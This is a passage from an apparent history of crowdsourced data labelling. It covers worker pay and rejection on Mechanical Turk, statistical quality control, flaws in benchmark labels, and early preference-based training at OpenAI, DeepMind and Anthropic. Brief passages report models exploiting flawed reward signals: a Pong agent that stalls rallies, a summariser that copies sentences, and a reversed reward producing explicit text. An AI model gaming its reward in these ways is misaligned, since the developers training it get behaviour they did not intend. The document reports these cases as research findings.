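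These results help reconcile the earlier studies. Shaw, Horton and Chen had offered a bonus of only three cents on top of 30, which may have been too little to notice. Yin and colleagues had offered bonuses of at least four times the basic pay, so even the smallest may have drawn out all the effort workers were willing to make. They had also offered every group a bonus, so their experiment could not show whether bonuses helped at all.

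Whether a bonus helped also depended on the task. A bonus improved performance when workers had to spot differences between pictures, but had little effect on transcribing handwriting and none that Ho and colleagues could detect on transcribing speech. Workers without a bonus already got 95% of the handwritten words right, which left little room for improvement. They got only 75% of the spoken words right because the speakers had heavy accents, and trying harder did not help workers who could not make out the words.

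Ho and colleagues suggest that requesters run a small trial at a fixed price to check whether workers who take longer give better answers. In the proofreading trial, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found, but there was no clear link between time and quality in either transcription task. Such a link doesn't prove that extra time improves the work, since careful people may be both slower and more accurate, but a requester can check for it before spending money on bonuses.

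### Uncertainty about being paid

Workers could not earn the unconditional dollar by doing better, so its effect needs a different explanation. Gratitude for a pleasant surprise was not the reason. Ho and colleagues told some workers in the picture task about the extra dollar in advance and others only after they had accepted the job. Both groups did about equally well, and better than workers on the lower pay.

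Ho and colleagues argue that every payment on Mechanical Turk works partly like a bonus, because workers know that a requester may reject poor work. In the proofreading experiment, they promised some workers the basic 50 cents as long as they found at least one mistake, and put the first mistake in the opening lines. Among workers with no bonus, those with this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. Removing the risk of rejection reduced quality by about as much as the $1 bonus had raised it.

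They expressed the worker's decision as a formula. A worker chooses the quality *q* that gives the highest value of

p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here *p* is the basic payment, *b* is the bonus and *c*(*q*) is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own estimates of the chance of getting each payment for work of quality *q*.

Suppose a worker thinks that being careful would raise the chance of approval from 80% to 95%. If the job pays 50 cents, being careful raises the expected payment by 7.5 cents. If it pays $1.50, the increase is 22.5 cents. A worker who wants at least 15 cents for the extra effort will be careful only at the higher rate. But if the worker is sure of being paid either way, being careful doesn't raise the expected payment, whatever the job pays.

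Ho and colleagues suggest a second explanation for what Mason and Watts found. Workers in earlier studies may have found the tasks easy or received instructions that made clear what work was acceptable. They would then have had little doubt about being paid, so higher pay would have given them no further reason to take care.

All these experiments used tasks whose answers the researchers could check. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* cautions that such findings depend on having objective criteria for good work, which researchers who collect opinions often lack.

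### The workers' side

Most workers used Mechanical Turk to earn extra money, but in a 2010 survey by Panos Ipeirotis, 12% of American workers and 27% of Indian workers said it was their main source of income.

Estimates of what Mechanical Turk workers earned vary widely. Ipeirotis put the average at $4.80 an hour in 2010. In the same year, Horton and Chilton estimated that workers would accept as little as $1.38 an hour. A 2018 analysis by Kotaro Hara and colleagues is usually cited for median earnings of about $2 an hour.

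Average earnings can be well above the median if a few people earn much more than the rest. The figures also depend on what counts as working time. A 50-cent task that takes five minutes pays $6 an hour, but the rate falls to $2.70 if the worker spends another five minutes finding each task and requesters reject one submission in ten. A requester who works out a fair price from the time on task alone will therefore overestimate what workers earn per hour. Counting all the time between accepting a task and submitting it can underestimate hourly earnings, because the worker may have stopped for lunch in the middle.

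Workers particularly resented rejection because they might never learn the reason for it and had little power to challenge it. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon, a tool that let workers review requesters and read each other's reviews before accepting a task, which gave them some of the information Amazon did not provide. Bad reviews could make it harder for a requester to find workers, but they could not restore lost pay or repair a worker's approval rating.

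Fear of rejection can change workers' answers as well as their effort. Requesters often have no answer key, and a common reason for rejecting a submission is that it disagrees with the majority. If four workers call a message spam and a fifth does not, the requester may refuse to pay the fifth. This is reasonable if the fifth worker was careless, but it also punishes someone who noticed something the others missed.

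A worker who expects this has a reason to guess the majority's answer, since doing so would protect both their pay and their approval rating. If every requester followed the rule, a careful worker who honestly disagreed with the majority on 12% of items would end up with an approval rating of 88%, too low for the many tasks that require more than 90%.

For a question with a clear right answer, the two strategies usually lead to the same label. They can lead to different labels on questions like the emotion in a headline, where Snow and colleagues found that even experts often disagreed. A worker who finds a headline frightening but expects that others won't would do better to enter a low score. Ho and colleagues measured effort, so their experiments do not show how often workers adjust their answers in this way. But if many do, their labels will be more alike than their opinions, and a requester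 who takes agreement as a sign of quality will overestimate the quality of the data.

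## Judging labels without an answer key, 1979–2016

Requesters buy labels because they don't already have the right answers, so they must decide which labels to keep and which workers to pay mostly from the labels themselves. Statisticians and computer scientists have developed several methods for doing this. Each assumes something about how people make mistakes or how they try to get paid, and can give badly misleading results when that assumption is false.

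### What a majority vote can correct

The simplest method is to ask several people and keep the most popular answer. Suppose three workers answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong with probability *e*, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

error = 3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

If each worker is wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote of three workers is wrong 10.4% of the time, and a vote of five is wrong 5.8% of the time. Voting helps much less when the workers are less accurate. At an individual error rate of 40%, a vote of three still gets 35% of the labels wrong, and at 60%, voting makes the labels worse.

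Voting cannot remove mistakes that everyone makes. Suppose each worker is still wrong on 20% of items, but a tenth of the items fool everybody. Each worker is then wrong on one in nine of the remaining items. A majority vote of three workers is now wrong on 13% of all items, and adding workers cannot bring that below 10%.

A vote also counts every worker equally. Suppose one worker is right 90% of the time and two others click at random. The two clickers are both right a quarter of the time, and they split half the time, which leaves the careful worker to decide. The majority is therefore right 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 70%, of the time. The requester would do better to use only the careful worker's answers, but needs some way to identify that worker.

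### Estimating each worker's mistakes

Doctors faced this problem long before crowdsourcing. Several doctors may take a history from the same patient and record different answers, with no way to look up which is correct. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the correct answers.

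Their model describes each worker with a table called a confusion matrix. Each row covers one true answer and gives the chances that the worker will choose each possible answer when that one is true. This holds more information than a single accuracy figure. For example, a nervous moderator might catch 99% of abusive messages but also flag 30% of harmless ones, so this moderator's "harmless" labels are much stronger evidence than their "abusive" labels.

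Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with two categories, which could be two senses of a word. Sense 1 accounts for 20% of the word's uses and sense 2 for 80%. Three workers have these confusion matrices:

| Worker | Answers when sense 1 is true | Answers when sense 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75% "1", 25% "2" | 40% "1", 60% "2" |
| Second | 65% "1", 35% "2" | 30% "1", 70% "2" |
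| Third | 90% "1", 10% "2" | 20% "1", 80% "2" |

For one sentence, the first two workers answer "1" and the third answers "2". To weigh the two possibilities, multiply how common each sense is by the chance that each worker would have answered as they did:

sense 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

sense 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Sense 2 has 89% of the total, so the model chooses it over the majority's answer. Much of that probability comes from sense 2 being more common. If both senses were equally common, the third worker's answer would still win, but its probability would be only 66%.

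This calculation needs the confusion matrices, and working them out seems to require the true answers. Dawid and Skene estimated both with the EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm. It starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each worker's error rates as if the guess were correct. It then uses those error rates to make a better guess at the answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene described this as a "slow but sure way" of finding them.

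A small invented example shows a reliable minority winning. Five people answer eight yes-or-no questions, for which "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. A and B get all eight right. C, D and E click at random and get four right each. On the eighth question, where the right answer is "yes", all three happen to click "no" and outvote A and B. On each of the other seven, at least one of the three is right, so the majority is right.

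To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a single accuracy for each worker instead of a full matrix. A and B match the majority on seven questions out of eight, and C, D and E each match it on five. In the next step, each "yes" from A or B multiplies the odds of "yes" on the eighth question by 0.875 / 0.125, or 7. Each "no" from the others divides them by 0.625 / 0.375, or about 1.7. The resulting odds are more than 10 to 1 in favour of "yes".

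| Round | Accuracy of A and B | Accuracy of C, D and E | Chance that the eighth answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 62.5% | 91% |
| 2 | 97% | 51% | 99.9% |

By the second round, the random clickers have almost no influence. A and B agreed with each other more often than guessers would have, which showed that they weren't guessing. Snow and colleagues had weighted their workers using items with known answers, but this method needs only the overlapping labels.

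The model can also handle workers whom a requester might dismiss. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that a worker who says "1" 90% of the time whatever the truth has two identical rows in the matrix, so the worker's label cancels out of the calculation. Someone who favors one answer may often disagree with other workers and still supply useful evidence once the model accounts for this bias. Even a worker who is always wrong on yes-or-no questions is as informative as one who is always right.

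But if most workers are wrong more often than right, the labels are equally consistent with a majority that is usually right and one that is usually wrong. An algorithm that starts from the majority vote will normally treat the majority as reliable. Passonneau and Carpenter never saw this happen in their data.

Shared mistakes are a more likely source of trouble. The model assumes that, for a given true answer, workers make mistakes independently. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a collection of news texts in which annotators all tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. The model doesn't account for an item's difficulty, so it treats their agreement as strong evidence. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends the model by estimating how hard each item is, how well it separates good annotators from bad, and how easily someone could guess the answer. These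 additions help with items that cause scattered mistakes, but the extended model still can't distinguish an item that leads everyone to the same wrong answer from an easy one.

Passonneau and Carpenter tried the original model on a collection in which trained annotators had marked the senses of 116 words, with agreement ranging from very high to no better than chance. They had crowd workers relabel 45 of the words, with up to 25 people per sentence, for less than half the cost of the trained annotators. For most sentences, the model assigned a high probability to one sense, even for words on which the trained annotators had agreed poorly. This is encouraging, but those probabilities are only as reliable as the assumption that workers make errors independently. With 25 labels per sentence, even a modest tendency for workers to misread a sentence in the same way can lead the model to assign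 a very high probability to the wrong sense.

### Test questions, and how workers shared them

Companies that sold crowd labour wanted to catch bad workers during a job rather than months later in a statistical analysis. CrowdFlower, which passed requesters' tasks on to workers from Mechanical Turk and other markets, relied heavily on test questions, dropping workers who got too many wrong and discarding their labels. Workers could see which test questions they had missed and why, so the tests also trained them.

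A test has to be fairly long to be useful on yes-or-no work. If the pass mark is 70%, someone clicking at random has a 17% chance of passing on ten questions and a 6% chance on twenty. If one item in five is a test question, each new label costs 25% more.

The method assumes that people treat test questions like any others. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) credits David Evans of the online education company Udacity with the concern that students who must grade a few sample assignments accurately before grading their classmates might try hard only on the samples. Hiding the test questions among the real work prevents this as long as they stay hidden.

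The tests did not always stay hidden, because requesters wrote only a few and showed them to many people. Suppose a job has 10,000 ordinary items and 50 tests, and two friends each do 200 ordinary items and all the tests. By chance they will have about four ordinary items in common, so almost anything they both remember seeing is a test. They can then give other workers a list of the answers, or use it themselves with a second account. From then on, the tests measure whether a worker has the list, and workers who intend to cheat are the most likely to have it.

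In 2011 David Oleson and colleagues at CrowdFlower described a method they called programmatic gold, "gold" being the trade's word for items with known answers. Their software made new tests by introducing errors into items that had already been answered correctly. If workers were checking restaurants' web addresses, for example, a program could take a correct entry, swap in the address of another restaurant in the same town and record "wrong" as the answer. One verified entry can yield many tests, so a list of answers shared among workers goes out of date quickly. The requester can also produce more tests of whatever kind workers are getting wrong. But a program can only introduce errors that somebody has thought of, and workers may learn to recognise altered entries.

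### Paying people for honest answers

Requesters without an answer key can still reward workers for matching each other's answers, as the ESP game did, but this encourages people to hide unusual opinions. Peer prediction researchers instead look for payment rules that make honesty the best strategy.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser gave the field the name "peer prediction" in 2005. Their rule turns a person's answer into a forecast of what someone else will say, and pays according to the forecast's accuracy. Suppose 75% of people like a photograph. Someone who likes it should expect 80% of others to like it too, and someone who dislikes it should expect 60% to like it. If the rule instead paid people for matching each other's answers, the person who dislikes the photograph would expect to earn more by lying.

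Now let the answer "like" stand for a forecast of 80% and "dislike" for a forecast of 60%, and charge a penalty equal to the square of the forecast's error. A person who dislikes the photograph believes that the other will say "like" with probability 0.6. The expected penalties are:

- Honest answer, "dislike": 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24
- False answer, "like": 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28

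An honest answer now brings a smaller penalty than a dishonest one, even for someone in the minority. A person who likes the photograph also receives a penalty of 0.16 for saying so, compared with 0.20 for denying it.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, the designer must know the 80% and the 60% in advance. Second, if everyone always says "like", every 80% forecast is followed by a "like", and the penalty falls to 0.04, which is lower than the penalty for honesty. This pattern is an equilibrium because nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it. As in the low-effort equilibrium of the ESP game, players can get stuck there without doing anything that looks irrational.

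Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't need the designer's forecasts. Each person gives their own answer and a guess at how everyone else will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The idea is that people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so their honest answer is the one most likely to beat the average prediction. According to Dasgupta and Ghosh, honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward, but this is guaranteed only when a very large number of people answer each question. A requester who buys three or five labels per item can't rely on that guarantee.

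### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

Dasgupta and Ghosh looked for a rule that would work with a few labels per item and also reward effort. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser could assume that people already had opinions, because a diner knows whether the meal was good. But a worker paid to check images has to spend time looking at them to form a judgment.

Their solution uses the fact that each worker labels many items. For every item, the rule compares a worker with one other person who labelled it, then subtracts the agreement that one would expect from the pair's answers to different items:

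score = agreement on the same item − expected agreement across different items

Suppose "good" and "bad" are equally common answers and that workers who look carefully are right 80% of the time. Two honest workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they match on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of shared items. Two people who always say "good" match on 100%, which is why a simple matching rule fails. The subtraction changes the order:

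| Strategy of both workers | Same item | Different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look and answer honestly | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
| Always say "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Click at random | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Two honest workers judging different, unrelated pictures give matching answers only half the time. A worker who always says "good" matches others just as often on different pictures as on the same one, and so earns nothing. The score is the numerator of Cohen's kappa (observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance), used as a payment.

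Workers also earn more by being more accurate. If the partner is right 80% of the time, a worker who improves from 80% to 90% accuracy goes from 18 points to 24, while one who stops looking at the items drops to zero. The requester then sets the pay per point high enough to make looking worthwhile. This gets expensive when one answer is rare. If 90% of the items are "good", two honest workers who are each right 80% of the time still agree on 68% of the items, but their answers to different items would match about 61.5% of the time, so they score only 6.5 points for the same effort.

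Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that honest effort is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more, provided that workers cannot tell in advance which items to neglect. They also showed that a few trusted people who always answer honestly are enough to stop universal low effort from being an equilibrium, because any chance of being matched with one of them makes examining an item pay better than guessing. The payment rule works without identifying these people.

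Some kinds of collusion still work. If all workers look carefully and report the opposite of what they saw, they agree just as often and still earn 18 points. This strategy does worse when some people always tell the truth, and Dasgupta and Ghosh consider it unnatural and risky. They also assume that workers don't know who their partners are. Two workers who found each other could copy answers on every item, and if they said "good" half the time, they would earn 100 − 50, or 50 points.

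Workers can earn as much without contacting each other if they follow a shared cue. Suppose a forum post tells them to say "good" whenever a picture's file number is even. Everyone who follows it agrees on every picture, but their answers to different pictures match only half the time, so they earn 50 points, nearly three times the reward for honesty. The proof doesn't cover this case because its model assumes that a worker who makes no effort guesses at random, independently of the item. Real items have many features that are quicker to notice than quality, and workers can use the same one without conspiring. If bright pictures look good at a glance, people in a hurry may all rely on brightness, and the formula will reward their agreement as if it came from careful study.

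### When disagreement is information

Majority votes, confusion matrices, test questions, and Dasgupta and Ghosh's score all assume that there is a right answer. *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (2018) notes that most quality-control methods assume exactly one correct answer per question, although even expert assessors disagree on questions such as whether a document is relevant to a search.

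Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, challenged the assumption directly. They asked workers to read sentences from medical texts and choose the relation between two highlighted terms, such as "treats", "prevents" or "causes". Every worker chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Workers disagreed about another sentence, which explained that DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War. A reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, since the shortage would otherwise not have mattered, but the sentence never states it. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement is "not noise but signal", because it showed which sentence was unclear.

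Combining the votes destroys that signal. For example, nine workers might say "treats" and six "prevents", when the Dawid–Skene model estimates each worker's accuracy at 80%. If those are the only two answers and they are equally common, the six "prevents" votes cancel six of the nine for "treats". The remaining three multiply the odds by 4 each, giving 64 to 1. The model would assign "treats" a probability above 98%, even though two-fifths of the workers understood the sentence differently. It would also count the six "prevents" votes as mistakes and lower those workers' estimated accuracy. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), a later study from the same line of work, argues that majority voting produces artificial data by enforcing a consensus that did not exist.

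Stricter instructions can also hide ambiguity, raising agreement by making annotators choose answers they may not believe. One set of guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as unchanging, so they had to label a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from Washington as evidence that she was located there.

Experts could not reliably supply the correct labels either. Medical experts agreed with each other on only 30% of the sentences, and the crowd's most popular answer matched theirs in 95% of the cases where they did agree. Expertise also led them to mislabel a sentence about the doctor who first identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. The experts marked "causes" because they knew it to be true. Lay readers did not, because the sentence does not say it.

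Aroyo and Welty therefore kept the whole distribution of answers. They gave each sentence a score for each relation:

score = votes for the relation / √(sum of the squares of all the vote counts)

If twelve workers all choose "treats", that label scores 1. If six choose "treats" and six "prevents", each scores 0.71. A program trained on these scores learns less from unclear sentences and is penalized less for getting them wrong. To distinguish careless workers from ambiguous sentences, the researchers set aside the least clear sentences and looked for people who regularly disagreed with the crowd on the rest and did not consistently agree with anyone else. They reported that this was more than 90% effective at finding poor workers. The distribution of answers settled down only at about 15 workers per sentence, several times as many as most requesters pay for.

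Their evidence doesn't support their most sweeping claim, that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". They report that the crowd was 81% accurate and the experts 79%, and they criticise the experts for seeing relations that were not in the text. Both the figures and the criticism make sense only if some readings are better than others. The typhus sentences do show something narrower and more useful, that a requester who stores one label per item cannot later tell which items were doubtful.

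### What was still wrong in famous test sets

Most well-known machine learning datasets went through some mixture of these checks, or had labels generated automatically from web pages and file names. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for the remaining errors in ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. Checking every label would have been too expensive, so they used software to find items where a trained model's prediction differed from the existing label. Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each of these items and could choose the existing label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five supported the existing label.

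On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ran from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. For ImageNet they used the contest's 50,000 validation images, because its official test labels are not public. The software flagged 5,440 of these, and the workers rejected the existing label for 2,916:

| Workers' verdict on the ImageNet image | Images |
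|---|---|
| The suggested label was right | 1,428 |
| Both labels applied | 597 |
| Neither label applied | 293 |
| No majority for any answer | 598 |

That is nearly 6% of the set, not counting mistakes the software missed. Northcutt and colleagues had experts examine 1,934 images, about half of which the software had not flagged. The experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 seconds for the Mechanical Turk workers. They found something wrong with 16% of the unflagged images, which raises the estimated error rate for the whole set to nearly 20%.

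Deng and colleagues had found that 99.7% of ImageNet's pictures belonged in their category. Much of the gap between the two results comes from pictures like the dog on a sofa, which would pass their check under either label but had only one accepted label in the contest. In the expert review, more than half of the problems among unflagged images were pictures to which two labels applied. The rest, about 7% of the unflagged images, had the wrong label even by the original standard. The contest also used 1,000 categories rather than the 80 that Deng and colleagues had checked, which may account for some of the remaining difference.

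Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 image-recognition models, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the 1,428 images with a clear correction. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks had learned to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes, or that researchers had gradually favoured designs that did well on the flawed test. Either would be a real-world case of what Reidsma and Carletta had simulated.

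Some of the reversal comes from how it was measured, though. A model that gives the original label for one of these images cannot also give the corrected one, so a high score on the original labels means a low score on the corrected ones. The suggested corrections also came from ResNet-50, which gives an advantage to similar models such as ResNet-18. The stable overall ranking is better evidence about the contest's past results. The reversal matters more for someone choosing a model with a test set that has more mislabelled images. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected labels once about 9% of the images were mislabelled in this way, compared with 2.9% in ImageNet.

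The audit also had to rely on a vote. When neither of the two labels was right, workers tended to pick the suggested one, whereas experts who took the time to look up the categories rejected both. The experts at first agreed on only 77% of the images and had to settle the rest by discussion. In a dataset of IMDb film reviews labeled positive or negative, the audit counted 725 labels as errors, but in 552 of those cases no answer won a majority among the five workers who read the review.

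## The first preference pipelines, 2017–2022

By 2017, people who bought labels could check them by having several workers label the same item, by including test questions, and by modeling each worker's mistakes statistically. Over the next five years, researchers at OpenAI, Google's AI lab DeepMind and the AI company Anthropic began training models on preference comparisons, which usually had no answer key. They used some of these checks and skipped others, mostly to save time or money.

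### Learning from video clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train systems for goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. Such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and paying people to watch all of it would be too expensive. People therefore judged less than 1% of what the system did, and a reward model trained on their judgments scored the rest.

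While the system practised, software cut one- to two-second clips from the recordings and showed them to a contractor in pairs. The contractor chose the better clip, called the pair a tie or clicked "can't tell", usually within three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward function. On Atari video games, training with 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results.

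The contractors were applying the researchers' criteria rather than much taste of their own. The researchers told them to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and defined "better" for each task. A hopping robot, for instance, was supposed to move its centre to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. Contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. The researchers could check the results against the true reward, which the system did not have access to. The backflip had no such reward, and the researchers made its 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour.

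The reward model needed new comparisons throughout training. In Pong, a reward model trained only on early clips sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not try to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Early clips show a beginner's play, so the reward model had learned only part of what makes play good.

### The reward model's loss

Fitting a reward model requires a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions match the raters' choices. Training adjusts the model to bring this number down. If a rater who saw request *x* preferred reply A to reply B, the loss that Ouyang and colleagues used for that pair is

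loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))) )

Here r(x, A) is the reward model's score for reply A, and the fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater will prefer A. If A scores 2 points more than B, that probability is 88%, and the loss is 0.13 if the rater chose A or 2.13 if the rater chose B. In the second case, training changes the scores much more, moving them closer together.

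*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, treats the fitting as a classification problem, as Microsoft's researchers did for Picture This. It uses the same formula, but a neural network calculates the scores, which Picture This stored individually. A comparison between two recipes therefore also changes the scores of recipes that nobody has compared.

Christiano and colleagues added up the scores of all the moments in a clip and assumed a 10% chance that the contractor had answered at random. The assumption limits the effect of a careless answer. If one clip is 6 points ahead, the plain formula gives the other clip a 0.25% chance of winning, so a mistaken click on it produces a loss of 6. With the allowance for random answers, the chance is 5.2% and the loss is about 3. The allowance is a cruder version of Dawid and Skene's method, with one fixed error rate for everybody instead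 of an estimate for each worker. The formula used by Ouyang and colleagues has no such term.

Ouyang and colleagues also had raters rank four to nine replies at a time, so one reading of the request yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it memorised its examples instead of learning general patterns. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a ranking together and averaging their losses.

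Once the reward model is ready, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's text pipelines subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

total reward = r(x, y) − β × log( new probability of y / old probability of y )

If training has made reply *y* ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β set to 0.05 the reply loses about 0.12 points. The penalty keeps the model's replies close to the kind of text raters have judged, where the reward model's scores are most reliable.

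### The summariser that copied

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. Freelancers working through the labelling company Scale AI read a text and chose the best of four continuations or summaries. Around 5,000 choices were enough to teach the model to continue a story cheerfully or vividly. Summarising Reddit posts and news articles took 60,000 choices per dataset, and the reward model trained on those choices then scored 2 million summaries.

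The trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The only summaries they liked better came from a program that copied the first three sentences of the source.

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for why raters preferred copied text. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had given no instructions about copying. They checked 30 summaries by each model from each of the two collections, and 26 and 29 of the copying model's were accurate. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, the figures were 8 and 19, because it often swapped names or ran sentences together. But accuracy alone did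 not seem to explain why raters preferred copied text to summaries written by people. The second explanation is that a rater can quickly see whether a sentence comes from the source, so raters who mainly checked for copying could work fast.

Scale AI had quality control, much of it familiar from crowdsourcing. A few trusted labellers judged a large set of items, and the items on which several of them agreed became test questions. The company mixed these with the real work and removed freelancers who did badly. All the test questions used text from the original model, so as training changed the model's writing, the real items came to look different from the tests, and an attentive freelancer could have told them apart. The tests also could not catch a habit that the trusted labellers shared. If those labellers too rewarded copying, the tests would have favoured freelancers who did the same.

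Training the model continuously on fresh labels made matters worse, because by the time the company identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels had already gone into the reward model. An earlier version of the task, which asked for scores from 1 to 10, had been even easier to game, since raters could fool the filter with simple strategies when most scores were 7 or 8.

Raters also had no way to alert the researchers to a problem. During one run, a programming error reversed the reward, and the model began to produce whatever raters liked least. They had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested giving raters something like the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota assembly line stop production.

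### Closer supervision

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to bring the raters' idea of quality closer to their own. They hired raters through the labelling companies Scale AI and Lionbridge and the freelancing site Upwork, and paid them by the hour rather than per comparison. During paid training, new raters sometimes immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement with the researchers stayed on.

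Before comparing two summaries, raters wrote down what they understood from each without seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might miss, and it kept raters from judging a summary just by matching its sentences to the source. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's tasks came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare raters. The researchers answered raters' questions in a chat room, held office hours, discussed disagreements by video call and dismissed the weakest performers. They also switched from collecting labels continuously to collecting them in large batches, so they had time to check the labels before training on them.

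In 2019, raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its author's own summary 97% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts in their later evaluations. Closer supervision is a likely reason for the change, although they had selected the posts and summaries more carefully too. They also guarded against copying by starting reinforcement learning from a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. In 2019, the same starting point had cut the copying of whole sentences on Reddit posts from 71% to 6%.

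For news articles, even the closely supervised raters preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human-written summary. The researchers reviewed 143 of these comparisons and closely examined the 20 in which raters had strongly preferred the copied text. In 13 of them, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The summaries were highlights from news websites, written for readers who could see the headline. Some of the rater behavior that looked like laziness in 2019 may therefore have been sound judgment.

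### Forty contractors and a few prolific crowdworkers

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent. They recruited about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates had to flag offensive or upsetting text, rank replies, and write careful answers to sensitive requests. They also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to judge offensive speech. As guidelines for selection, the researchers used at least 75% agreement with their own answers on the flagging and ranking tests and a score of 6 out of 7 for the writing.

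The contractors first wrote example replies, which OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 by imitation. They then ranked the model's replies to about 33,000 requests. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it in reinforcement learning to produce InstructGPT. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when ranking replies for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so they tested the model against a somewhat different standard from the one it had learned.

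At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) took a looser approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly letting raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Raters chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In one version of the task, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. *Constitutional AI* (2022) later gave most of this second task to a model.

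About 80% of the data came from Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic admitted only US-based workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification. The rest came through Upwork. Roughly 20 workers had produced most of the early data, and the researchers assessed them by reading their side of the conversations, expecting that people who wrote well would also judge well. They did not filter workers by how often their choices matched other people's, hoping that the variety of a larger dataset and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for this.

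Bai and colleagues paid Upwork workers by the hour and Mechanical Turk workers by the task. They found it easier to get very good conversations on Upwork, but the Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster. Although the two groups of regular workers were similar in size, the Mechanical Turk group supplied 80–85% of the comparisons in a typical week. The researchers aimed to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage and raised the rate for slower tasks. They instructed raters to reward only honest replies, but this did not lead the raters to check facts, and they often preferred replies containing web links that did not work.

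### Comparing the agreement figures

The text studies all reported how often people agreed, but the figures compare different people doing different tasks.

| Study | Who is compared | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two researchers | 61–62% | 25% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two raters, or a rater and a researcher | 38–46% | 25% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | A rater and a researcher | 77% | 50% |
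| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 73% | 50% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two raters | 72% | 50% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two screened raters | 73% | 50% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two unscreened raters | 77% | 50% |
| Bai and colleagues | A rater and a researcher | 63% | 50% |

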